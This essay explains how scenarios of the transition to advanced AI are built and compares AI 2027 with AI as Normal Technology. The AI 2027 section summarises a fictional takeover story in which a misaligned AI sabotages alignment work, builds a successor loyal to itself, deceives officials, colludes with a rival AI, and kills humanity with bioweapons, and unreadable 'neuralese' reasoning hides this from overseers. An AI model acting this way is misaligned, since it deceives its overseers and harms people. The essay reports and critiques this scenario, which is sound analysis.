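# How scenarios of the transition to advanced AI are built, and which futures they treat as the default

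## What a scenario is and what "default" can mean

A scenario is a detailed account of how events could unfold. Military planners began writing scenarios in the 1950s, and companies and governments followed. People who study artificial intelligence (AI) now use them to describe what may happen as AI systems match and then exceed human abilities. The use of scenarios in computing research is recent. For *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues searched ten years of papers in the library of the Association for Computing Machinery and found 59 that used scenarios to explore an emerging technology. Of those, 21 dealt mainly with AI, and 20 of the 21 were published in 2022 or later.

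AI scenarios differ in their dates and dangers. They also differ in which future is treated as the default, meaning the one that arrives by itself, and which futures are thought to need a special explanation. Scenario writers use "default" in at least five senses, often without saying which.

### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people. Definitions vary a little. The glossary of the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) defines it as human-level performance across most cognitive tasks, whether or not they are economically valuable. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Many authors expect the route from AGI to superintelligence to be automated AI R&D, in which AI systems do most of the research and engineering that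 produces the next AI systems, so each generation could speed up the development of the next. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff might last months, and a slow one many years.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. The worst outcome authors consider is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

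### Forecasts, scenarios and plans

A forecast assigns a probability to an event, such as a 30 per cent chance that some company will automate AI R&D by the end of 2030. A scenario connects many events into one account in which each leads to the next. For example, a company automates its research, a rival government notices, and spies steal the model. A plan lists what one actor intends to do. People confuse the three because a scenario usually contains forecasts of single events and often somebody's plan.

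Anyone can score a forecaster once the dates have passed, at least over many questions. A scenario is harder to score because it can get the order of events right and the years wrong, and many scenario writers never claimed that theirs would come true. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy, recommends scenarios as a complement to forecasting, partly because working through several futures helps to find the questions worth forecasting. The group also points out that forecasters normally start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, and there are no past transitions to advanced AI to count.

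### Predictive, exploratory and normative scenarios

*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson and colleagues, 2006) provides the standard division, which sorts scenarios by what the user wants to know. Predictive scenarios answer "What will happen?", exploratory scenarios answer "What can happen?", and normative scenarios start from a wanted outcome or policy and describe how it could come about.

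*AI 2027* is a predictive scenario that follows a fictional AI company from mid-2025 onwards. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) call it their best guess and give predictive accuracy as their goal. The year in the title was their modal year for AGI, meaning the single most likely one. Their median forecasts, the dates by which they thought AGI as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later. The median can be later than the mode when the probabilities decline slowly after their peak. For example, a forecaster may give 2027 a 15 per cent chance, more than any other year, and still put over half of the total probability after 2030.

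The Government Office for Science's five scenarios for 2030 are exploratory. They range from a slowdown in AI progress to a takeoff with misaligned systems, and the Office declines to say how likely any of them is.

*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, is a normative scenario. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and humanity holds off superintelligence until 2040. The group recommends this course but does not expect it. The scenario is also partly predictive, because the group does predict the agreement's later effects if the two countries sign it. Börjeson and colleagues concede that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, who wrote scenarios in the 1960s about the year 2000, would not have called a prediction a scenario.

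### From nuclear war to the price of oil

Kahn, an American game theorist, usually gets the credit for the scenario method. He joined the RAND Corporation, the research arm of the US Air Force, in 1947 and worked on nuclear strategy. Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn* explains that he had to rely on theory because nobody had ever fought the kind of war he was studying. According to Wilkinson and Kupers (2013) in *Living in the Futures*, a French school developed at the same time around Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel. The Americans came to attach probabilities to outcomes, while the French cared more about what should happen. Planners at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell knew both approaches but followed neither, and required first of all that a scenario be plausible.

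Wack (1985), who ran Shell's scenario work from 1971 to 1981, describes that work in *Scenarios*. Shell's 1965 planning system looked six years ahead and assumed that existing trends would continue. An early experiment in France replaced this single projection with a grid of four futures. Wack's team made the grid by combining two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce and whether France would liberalise its oil market or leave it alone. The team learned little from the exercise, because the grid quantified already familiar uncertainties and the strategies for the four futures conflicted with each other.

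Looking for consequences that were already on their way helped more. Wack gives the example of heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Once it has fallen, one can say that something extraordinary will happen at Rishikesh within two days and at Allahabad three or four days later. Shell's planners reasoned similarly about oil. Demand was climbing towards the limit of what producers could pump, and no country had both ample reserves and the ability to spend the extra revenue usefully. Producers would therefore hold output down at some point, and prices would jump. The planners presented this to top management in September 1972 and tentatively dated the disruption to 1975. It came in the autumn of 1973. Wack is describing his own success, but he admits that in the months after the presentation, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on what they had learned from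 the scenarios.

The grid was more successful outside Shell than within it. Peter Schwartz, who led Shell's scenario team in the early 1980s, later promoted it at the consulting firm Global Business Network. Many people now take it for the Shell method, but according to Wilkinson and Kupers it never was. To use the grid, a team chooses two critical uncertainties, meaning factors that are both highly important and highly uncertain, takes two extreme values of each, and writes a story for each of the four combinations.

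### Five senses of "default"

A default future is what an author thinks will happen unless something intervenes. Nearly everything depends on what counts as intervening.

Sometimes the default is the single most likely path, as in *AI 2027*. We can call this the most-likely default. Such a path can still be unlikely overall. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance given the steps before it, the whole story has a chance of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. It may still be more likely than any other story of similar detail.

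The unchanged-policy default is what happens if governments take no new measures. All five of the Government Office for Science's scenarios are defaults of this kind for the UK, because the Office left out any UK government intervention so that departments could test their policies against them. The Office gives no likelihoods, so none of the five is a most-likely default. A scenario without new policy would be a poor forecast, because governments rarely go years without responding to a large change, but it can still be the right baseline for judging a policy.

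Another kind of default is the argued default, where an author argues that the structure of a situation leads to some outcome unless people make a special effort to prevent it. In *AI 2040*, for example, the AI Futures Project does not expect humans to keep effective control once AIs become superintelligent if the race between AI companies continues. One can accept this claim and still think that people will probably make the effort. Readers often drop the condition from such a claim, or add a condition to a forecast that had none. Semafor presented *AI 2027* as a prediction that humanity will not survive "if AI progress continues unchecked". That reading is understandable, since the scenario has two endings and the more hopeful one involves a slowdown. But Kokotajlo and colleagues had offered a best guess about what will happen, and Semafor turned it into a claim about what happens without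 intervention.

The trend default is the future that follows if present trends continue. Goeminne and Mutombo, in *The field of scenarios*, read *The Limits to Growth* this way. That 1972 study projected population and resource use in a computer model, and on their reading it showed where the world was heading if no profound change occurred. With AI, the result depends heavily on which trend is extended. The economist Anton Korinek, in a set of three scenarios that Convergence Analysis cites, put "business as usual" beside AGI in about 20 years and AGI in about five, so business as usual stands for the case without AGI on either timetable. In the Government Office for Science's scenarios where AI progress continues on current trends, AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks by 2030. Either author could claim to have assumed nothing new, but extending ordinary economic life leads to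 a very different future from extending AI capability.

The last sense is the planning default, the case an organisation prepares for. The organisation may think this case improbable, as when a city builds its walls for the worst flood in a century. It can also prepare for several cases at once: the Government Office for Science hopes that its five scenarios will serve all of government as a "shared baseline". Shell's planners deliberately changed their company's planning default in 1973. Most managers regarded the coming oil disruption as the exotic possibility, but the planners made it the "surprise-free" scenario, the one everybody should expect. A planning default can also arise by accident. In the mid-1970s Shell commonly issued scenarios in threes, which, Wilkinson and Kupers report, tempted managers to treat the middle one as the best guess. From 1989 Shell normally issued two.

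To see how much the senses of "default" can differ, suppose a country's law requires a radiologist to sign every X-ray report. Now consider a future in which radiologists still sign every one in 2035.

- It is the unchanged-policy default, because the law demands it.
- It is not the most-likely default. Parliament has a bill that would drop the rule and make the state liable for errors, and forecasters give the bill a 70 per cent chance.
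- It is not the trend default either. The number of radiologists has fallen for ten years, and if it goes on falling there will be too few to sign everything.
- A lawyer argues that insurers would insist on the signature even without the law, unless the state took over the liability. On her reasoning it is the argued default.
- The largest hospital chain trains staff for exactly this future, because a shortage of radiologists would cost it more than a surplus. For the chain it is the planning default.

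Two people in this country could agree on every fact and still argue about whether the signed X-ray is "the default".

### Four grounds for leaving a future out

No author can describe every possible future. With *n* factors of two values each, there are 2ⁿ combinations, and real studies use more than two values. Convergence Analysis describes a study by Kilian and colleagues in which 14 factors, with 47 values among them, allowed 15,116,544 combinations. The study ended with four scenarios. Leaving out so many combinations requires reasons, and some reasons are much better than others.

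A future can be ruled out if it contradicts itself. For example, AI cannot do nearly all paid work while nearly everybody keeps their old job. The Government Office for Science checked for such contradictions using morphological analysis, which means listing every combination of values of the variables and removing those that do not fit together. However, a combination can look contradictory when it is only strange.

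A default future can be improbable. Shell's planners included an improbable scenario in their 1972 set for teaching purposes and called it the "three-miracles" scenario. In it, oil stayed plentiful, and Wack lists what that would have required. Explorers would have had to make large finds in every oil province at once, and Shell's own exploration staff put the chance at 30 per cent for each province alone. (For three independent provinces, the combined chance is 0.3³, or under 3 per cent.) Producing countries would have had to drain their reserves to suit their customers. There also could have been no war, accident or surge in demand that called for spare capacity, because there would have been no spare capacity. The managers who read the scenario had been expecting something close to it all along, as a continuation of the trend, and they saw that it was improbable only when somebody wrote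 out what it required.

A future may also be left out because it is irrelevant to the decision at hand. When the UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the Government Office for Science's scenarios, it treated high AI capability as given and dropped both futures in which AI progress slows. It reasoned that the strategic question for health and care is how the UK system deploys and governs advanced AI, not whether advanced AI will exist. This judgement of relevance depends on a forecast. If progress might well slow before 2030, a health service that has made staffing and purchasing decisions on the opposite assumption has a problem worth planning for.

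Finally, a future may be missing because the author never thought of it. Nothing in the text shows such a gap, so it takes events or outsiders to find it. Wack reprints a range of forecasts for world oil demand that a large and well-respected oil company drew up in 1978. By 1984 actual demand lay far outside the range. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* said that it left out a future in which the US government simply takes over the AI companies, and thought the political motives for a takeover were strong. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) suspects that writers on AI concentrate on utopia and catastrophe, and that few explore the many futures in between.

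## AI 2027: one storyline written as a best guess

In *AI 2027* (April 2025), Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote a single storyline and tried to get it right, whereas the Government Office for Science wrote five futures and declined to rank them. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American AI company, as its AI systems take over its research. In October 2027 the story splits into two endings. In one, the AIs kill nearly everyone in 2030, and in the other, a small group of people keeps control of them.

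### How the authors wrote it

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean worked out the content of AI 2027, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. Kokotajlo and colleagues started at the present day and wrote one period at a time, the first running up to mid-2025. They kept asking "what would happen next" until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started over.

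*AI 2027* was written without a particular ending in mind, and the ending it reached was human extinction. The writers added a second branch only afterwards, because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. They found this harder, since they had to reach a good result from a bad position. They considered the first ending the most plausible, and wrote the second to show how humans would most likely stay in control, assuming they do. They recommend neither ending as a roadmap, and kept their recommendations for later work, which became *AI 2040*.

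AI 2027 draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play companies and governments, and on comments from over 100 readers. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page gives higher counts of over 30 exercises and hundreds of reviewers. The exercises start from the story's April 2027 because the group regards this as the last moment that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction. Most end with superintelligence, but by very different routes. Sometimes governments leave everything to the leading company, sometimes China invades Taiwan, and a few runs end in a world war. The group had therefore seen the same starting point lead to many futures before it published two.

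In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains why the scenario is so detailed. He says vague claims are more likely to be true, but specific ones are worth working out even when each is unlikely. The group wanted to write the most plausible story it could at that level of detail. However, readers may think a vivid story is more likely than the group does.

### The 2021 predecessor

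Kokotajlo had written a similar storyline in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. His blog post "What 2026 Looks Like" described the next five years of AI as if they were history. He foresaw the rise of chatbots, models that reason step by step in text, the use of extra computing power when a model answers, American controls on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million.

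In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander lists what Kokotajlo got wrong. Kokotajlo expected two events later than they happened. The export controls came in late 2022, not mid-2024, and AI beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in late 2022, three years before his date. He also expected a wave of AI-generated propaganda that did not appear.

This is a good record for a forecast made in 2021, though the people praising it are mostly Kokotajlo's co-authors, and Alexander admits that they may not be so lucky again. It also covers the easier part of the problem, because the old post stops in 2026, before AI does much of its own research. *AI 2027* bases its own forecast up to the end of 2026 largely on extending straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. It describes everything after that as much less predictable, because AI then starts to change those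 trends.

### The progress multiplier

In the story, the AI agents of 2025 are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable at work. OpenBrain concentrates on making them good at AI research, since a company that automates its own research can get ahead of its competitors. By early 2026, its model Agent-1 gives it an "AI R&D progress multiplier" of 1.5, which means that OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it.

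The multiplier applies only to progress in algorithms, meaning better methods of turning computing power into performance. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of current AI progress to algorithms and the other half to growth in computing power, which AI does not speed up in the story's early stages. If *m* is the multiplier, overall progress is therefore about (*m* + 1)/2 times as fast as normal.

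| Date in the story | Newest system | Multiplier *m* | Overall speed, (*m* + 1)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | 2 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | 2.5 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 10 | 5.5 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | 25.5 |

AI 2027 rounds these overall speeds down, to about 2 in March and about 5 in June. Agent-3 is a superhuman coder, which AI 2027 defines as an AI that does any coding task as well as the company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, equal to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times normal speed. The March figure is still low because research also requires judgement about what to try, and experiments that take time to run. If coding took up three quarters of a project and now took no time at all, the project would finish four times as fast,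 and more coders would not help. AI 2027's own figure of 4 is an uncertain best guess.

AI 2027 also works through the example of a multiplier of 100. If the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, has been halving every year, it would halve every 3.65 days with this multiplier, but not for long. If human researchers would have run into diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten years, the AIs would reach them after 18 to 37 days. By then the cost would have halved five to ten times, to between 1/32 and 1/1,024 of its starting level. A very large multiplier therefore produces a short burst of progress, and the size of the total gain depends on where the limits are.

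For each step after the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated how long human researchers would need, then shortened that time by the speed-up they expected from AI. A step that would take people five years takes six months at a steady multiplier of 10. In the racing ending, this pace leads to an AI that surpasses people at all AI research in August 2027 and to superintelligence in December. They consider this pace roughly their median guess but think it could plausibly be five times faster or slower, so the year in the story could have been ten weeks or five years.

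### Theft, race and vote

In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2. They use an insider's credentials to access about 25 servers and copy about 4 per cent of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from each, all in less than two hours. DeepCent, the fictional Chinese company, uses the stolen model to speed up its own research. It has about half of OpenBrain's computing power and cannot catch up, but by the autumn it is only two months behind. Anyone at OpenBrain who wants to pause now has to justify risking that lead.

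Agent-4 is a reason to pause because it is better than any human at AI research and is misaligned. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks, but rewarded honesty only where someone could check the answer. The evidence against it is circumstantial. For example, Agent-4 gets better at some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to it, as if it had been sabotaging them. Someone leaks the safety team's memo to the press, and the White House sets up a committee of officials and company executives to oversee OpenBrain.

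In Kokotajlo and colleagues' racing ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 rather than the company. Agent-5 gives officials such good advice that they stop wanting to restrain it. America and China hand their weapons factories to AI, and in 2029 the two countries' AIs use a peace treaty as cover for a bargain with each other. Their joint successor, Consensus-1, waits until its robots no longer need people, then releases biological weapons in mid-2030.

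In the other ending, the majority votes to slow down, so a change of two votes makes the difference between human survival and extinction. OpenBrain cuts the copies of Agent-4 off from their shared memory, brings in outside researchers, catches the copies telling contradictory lies and shuts them down. Their replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read, but it is a weaker researcher, with a multiplier of 20 against Agent-4's 70. To protect the lead, the President forces OpenBrain's American competitors to sell it most of their computing power. OpenBrain's later systems are aligned, and by 2030 a world government under obvious American control is taking shape. Alexander thinks "technofeudalism" would be a fair name for rule by the few executives and officials in charge.

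In the slowdown ending, superintelligence arrives in April 2028, only four months later than in the racing ending. Both endings include an arms race, and in both, AIs run the economy and negotiate a treaty. The endings differ in whether OpenBrain solves alignment in time.

### What the story takes for granted

The default in *AI 2027* is that companies and governments race, that AI automates AI research, and that nothing from outside interrupts either process. Both endings leave out three large possibilities. The first is that AI progress stalls, or that firms adopt AI so slowly that its effects spread over decades, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect. The second is a war between the great powers, although Chinese leaders discuss invading Taiwan and the Pentagon draws up plans to attack Chinese data centres. The third is government regulation strong enough to stop AI development.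 *AI 2027* explains in a footnote that Congress and the courts do not step in because they are too slow, too divided or deferential, and too poorly informed. In the slowdown ending, diplomats consider a pause or an international regulator in December 2027 but achieve neither.

The story depends almost as much on a technical assumption, that in March 2027 OpenBrain's models switch from reasoning in English to reasoning in "neuralese", long lists of numbers that carry far more information than words but that humans cannot read. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, no leading company had built this into its best models when they wrote. They also concede that if the first AIs to automate research still think in mostly honest English, people will notice misalignment much more easily and the story becomes considerably more optimistic. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain saves itself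 largely by going back to models that reason in English.

The essay *My response to AI 2027* (2025) objects that the extinction scene assumes technologies far beyond today's but lets only one side use them. A world that can build such weapons should also have much better defences against disease, so the plague is far from certain to work. This is a fair objection to the scene as written, but it assumes the defenders have AIs on their side. In the racing ending, every government takes its advice from AIs that are already working together. The objection would be much stronger in a world with many independent AI systems, some of them trustworthy.

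Progress in the scenario is also very smooth, with each new Agent arriving on schedule and no failed training run or chip shortage holding OpenBrain up for long. A forecaster who averages over many possible delays and lucky breaks will get a smooth line, but real history will include some of those delays. Stretching the timeline does not fully correct for this, because a delay could also change how governments respond. In the story, they fail partly because the decisive changes happen within months and mostly in secret. If a chip shortage stopped progress for two years just after Agent-2, the public and Congress would have that time to get used to a system that can hack as well as most experts, and might well act differently when Agent-3 came.

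### Why 2027, if the medians were later

When work on AI 2027 began in the summer of 2024, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the rapid growth in capabilities once AI improves AI, was 2027. By publication it had moved to 2028. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group kept the story's original date because 2027 was still the single year Kokotajlo considered most likely, "and because it would be annoying to change". His coauthors' medians were in the later 2020s or early 2030s.

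Forecasts of new technology often have a median later than the mode, because a project can take decades longer than expected but cannot finish before today. Take an invented forecaster with these probabilities:

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 16% | 36% |
| 2029 | 12% | 48% |
| 2030 | 10% | 58% |
| Later | 42% | 100% |

In this invented forecast, the mode is 2027 and the median, the year the cumulative probability passes 50 per cent, is 2030. The forecaster can call 2027 the most likely year while giving it only a one-in-five chance. Alexander suggests reading AI 2027 as an "80th percentile fast" scenario, meaning that about four in five futures are slower, and this example happens to match that.

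None of this is clear from the title, which names a single year. In November 2025 the authors added an explanatory note to the top of the scenario, and in January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a post correcting misunderstandings about how its forecasts had changed.

### The fight over the timelines model

AI 2027 came with a statistical model of when a superhuman coder would arrive. The model relies on a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR records how long skilled people need for each task, and an AI's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds a given share of the time, usually 50 or 80 per cent. An AI with a 50 per cent horizon of one hour completes half of the tasks that take a person an hour. METR had found that the horizon for coding tasks doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. Kokotajlo and colleagues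 assumed that the doublings might keep getting faster, in which case AIs could handle software tasks worth years of human work by March 2027. They also allowed for the gap between METR's tidy tasks and real jobs.

In June 2025 a computational physicist writing under the pseudonym titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. He rejected the arguments for ever-faster doublings and argued that the version the model's authors called exponential was not exponential.

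A simplified calculation shows why the ever-faster doublings matter so much. Suppose that the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then take 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months wherever it starts. Going from one hour to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 11 doublings, or about 27 months. Starting from one second adds 12 more doublings but only about nine months, whereas it would add four years if every doubling took four months. The results of a model of this shape therefore depend very little on how good AI is today, even though the forecast is based on measuring that. One of the model's authors conceded in the discussion that its results for very short starting horizons were probably wrong. He added that he would have thought such a steep curve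 much less likely if AI had still been at that level.

The AI 2027 authors also made a plain mistake by showing the public a curve that did not match their simulations. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply that defends the use of imperfect models, accepts this fault and several others. The AI 2027 authors replaced the graph in December 2025. Lifland had already released an updated model in June, but titotal thought that most of his objections still applied to it.

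The authors also replied that the model had informed the story but was not its basis. Lifland's account supports this, since he told AXRP that the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. But if the date did not come from the model, it came from Kokotajlo's judgement, and readers who took the simulations as independent support for it have reason to be less confident in it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, thinks that titotal sometimes asks for too close a fit with past data. That may be right for a rough forecast, but titotal is still correct about what this particular model could show.

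### How the predictions have done

On 12 February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means that the world is moving exactly as fast as the scenario.

| Prediction | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
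| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over other American companies | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Progress on the quantitative predictions ran at about 65 per cent of the story's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on track. Some of the qualitative predictions were easy, and the authors admit that their account of how companies train models was already true when they published it. The 65 per cent figure is an average by category, which the authors used because seven of the 15 quantitative predictions concern computing power. A simple average over all 15 gives a more flattering 75 per cent.

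Measured progress on METR's time horizon, relative to the forecast, depends heavily on which predicted curve is used. The 80 per cent horizon was moving at 0.66 times the predicted pace according to the originally published curve, but 1.04 times the pace according to a corrected curve from the same model.

The takeoff in the story starts 21 months after publication and ends about 32 months after it. At 65 per cent of that pace, it would start after roughly 32 months and end after roughly 49, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, which moves the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

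Their personal forecasts also moved later during 2025. In July they had already announced changes to the model that pushed its median back by a year and a half, and in December they replaced it with a new one. By February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029, with superintelligence about a year later. Lifland's was in the early 2030s, with superintelligence about two years later. Other forecasters had overshot too. Respondents to a survey about AI in 2025 expected a score of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the result was 81. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* suggests that forecasters as a whole should not change their minds much over such misses. It also points out that two people can expect the same test scores and disagree by many years about when human-level AI will arrive, because one thinks the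 tests measure less.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The whole chain depends on the multiplier, where the prediction was least accurate. In the story, AI speeds up research on algorithms by a factor of 1.9 at the end of 2026. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that the speed-up in late 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for early 2025.

The AI Futures Project changed its mind about the initial speed-up from AI because of a randomised trial by METR. Open-source developers were allowed to use AI tools from early 2025 on some tasks and not on others, and the tasks took longer with AI. The result came out after *AI 2027*, and the Project explains that its starting estimate would have been lower if the result had come out earlier. In an exchange on the newsletter Second Thoughts, one of the graders said that the bad mark mostly reflects a new view of how large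 the speed-up was to begin with, rather than how quickly it is growing.

The evidence on the other side comes from the AI companies. Anthropic asked its technical staff how much faster AI made their coding, and the median answer was twice as fast. Even if this is accurate, research as a whole speeds up by less. If half of a project is coding and the other half is waiting for experiments, doubling the speed of coding shortens the project by only a quarter. The staff's answers may also be inaccurate. A reader of the grading noted that estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, ranged from 30 to 700 per cent, and that METR's trial had shown how poor such self-reports can be. But the trial tested early-2025 tools on outside developers, so it is weak evidence about later models inside the companies that build them.

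The corrected curve implies an 80 per cent time horizon of about three working weeks at the end of 2026. It will be hard to tell whether AI has reached it, because METR said in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), by a sceptic who found the scenario "way off", makes the opposite forecast, that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself at the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo doubt that anyone will be able to say with much confidence by the end of 2026 whether takeoff will begin in 2027.

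## AI as Normal Technology: slow diffusion as the baseline

Two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* offered a rival default. In this essay, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to change most of economic life, but over decades, as electricity and the internet did. The delay comes from diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and daily life after its invention, so their forecast depends much less on the speed of AI research than *AI 2027* does.

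The word "normal" has confused readers. In *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum takes Narayanan and Kapoor to expect that AI will gradually become able to replace people in much of what they do, and thinks "normal" is the wrong word for that. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. In a guide published later in 2025 in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they write that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title but would not have marked the contrast with people who expect superintelligence.

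### A default taken from history

Narayanan and Kapoor describe slow diffusion as the "median outcome", though they put no probabilities on it. They assume that AI resembles earlier technologies closely enough to follow the same patterns, unless there is specific evidence that it doesn't. Like the default in *AI 2027*, theirs is a trend default, but they extend the pace at which societies have absorbed inventions, whereas Kokotajlo and colleagues extend the growth of computing power and test scores. Their default is also partly a recommendation, since they think people should keep AI as a tool under human control.

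*AI as Normal Technology* doesn't offer a storyline. When the *AI 2027* team asks Narayanan and Kapoor what the world will look like in 2027, they answer that it will look much like 2025, and they decline to answer for 2035 or 2045. They argue that dated scenarios only make sense to people who already hold the opposing view, because human and political choices could still lead to very different futures. They compare themselves to somebody at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers. This is reasonable, but it makes their forecast harder to grade than *AI 2027*, because a forecast of "decades" cannot be proved wrong for many years.

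Any historical analogy also depends on the choice of comparison. Narayanan and Kapoor reject numerical estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe because there is no useful class of similar past events to count. Yet their own forecast treats electricity, computers and the internet as such a class. The two positions are compatible if they are extrapolating the behaviour of people and organisations, which have adopted many technologies before, but then the forecast holds only while people and organisations are still the ones adopting the technology.

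### Four stages and their speed limits

The essay distinguishes between inventing AI methods, building products and using them. The later guide splits use into two stages, making four in all. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example of each stage.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas; computing power is scarce and expensive |
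| Products | An AI code editor | Products must become reliable; much of what workers know is not written down |
| Early adoption | Individuals create simple apps with AI | People need time to change their habits and learn where the tool fails |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Firms, professions and laws have to change, often together |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the four stages take 2, 5, 8 and 15 years. A tenfold speed-up in AI research, the first stage, would shorten the total only from 30 years to 28.2. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds even if progress in methods becomes arbitrarily fast. The argument could fail if AI got good enough to build the products and reorganise the firms, because the later stages would then shorten too.

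"AI as Normal Technology" illustrates the limit on how fast products can improve with two systems that learn from experience. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars collected better data, but this took over two decades because a car that makes mistakes on the road can kill somebody. Many jobs pose a milder form of the same problem. An AI that books travel also has to learn from its mistakes, and customers don't want to pay for those mistakes.

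Tests can hide such errors. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own checks but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which revealed the diagnosis in old records but didn't help detect sepsis in a new patient. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about GPT-4's reported score in the top tenth on the bar exam. The exam mostly tests recall of legal knowledge, which language models are good at, rather than the ability to prepare a case.

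"AI as Normal Technology" supports its claim that high-stakes work adopts AI slowly partly with a list of about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these still run on simple statistical methods that are decades old. The paper's companion guide gives an example of slow change in institutions, air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks are obvious.

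### Electricity, 1882 to 1930

Electrification is Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical case. Electric power went on sale in 1882 and, according to Inc42's *AI And Electricity*, made up 5 per cent of all power in 1900, 53 per cent in 1920 and 78 per cent in 1930. The economic historian Paul David, whom they cite, found that the benefits did not appear in the productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station.

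Electric technology was mostly ready by the early 1890s, but factory owners put it into buildings that still followed the centralised layout of steam power, and they gained little. The large gains came when they redesigned the whole factory around the production line. Workers then had more freedom in how they did their jobs, so firms also had to hire and train differently. Industries could only learn all this by trial and error.

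The gains from steam were also slow to arrive. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that they came only after 1830, because the industries that used steam were at first too small a part of the economy to matter much.

If AI spread at the same pace as electricity, counting from ChatGPT's release in late 2022, it would reach the 5 per cent mark in 2040 and pass half around 2060. These dates are not serious predictions, but they illustrate what "decades" could mean. They also depend heavily on the starting date. If the count began with the Dartmouth conference of 1956, where researchers hoped to make significant progress on AI in two months, AI should have passed both marks long ago. The analogy can therefore suggest how fast AI might spread, but not how far along it is now.

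AI can also reach customers without new wiring. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that companies can now offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of people at once, and that this has probably made diffusion slightly faster. They think it *feels* much faster because people have to keep deciding whether to use each new capability. In the 1990s, most people didn't face that decision for years because prices were high and connections were slow.

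### Why they do not plan for superintelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep growing indefinitely, but they reject the idea of a single scale of intelligence on which AI rises far above humans. They argue that what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and that people have always increased their power through tools. They therefore think AI should be compared with people who are using AI.

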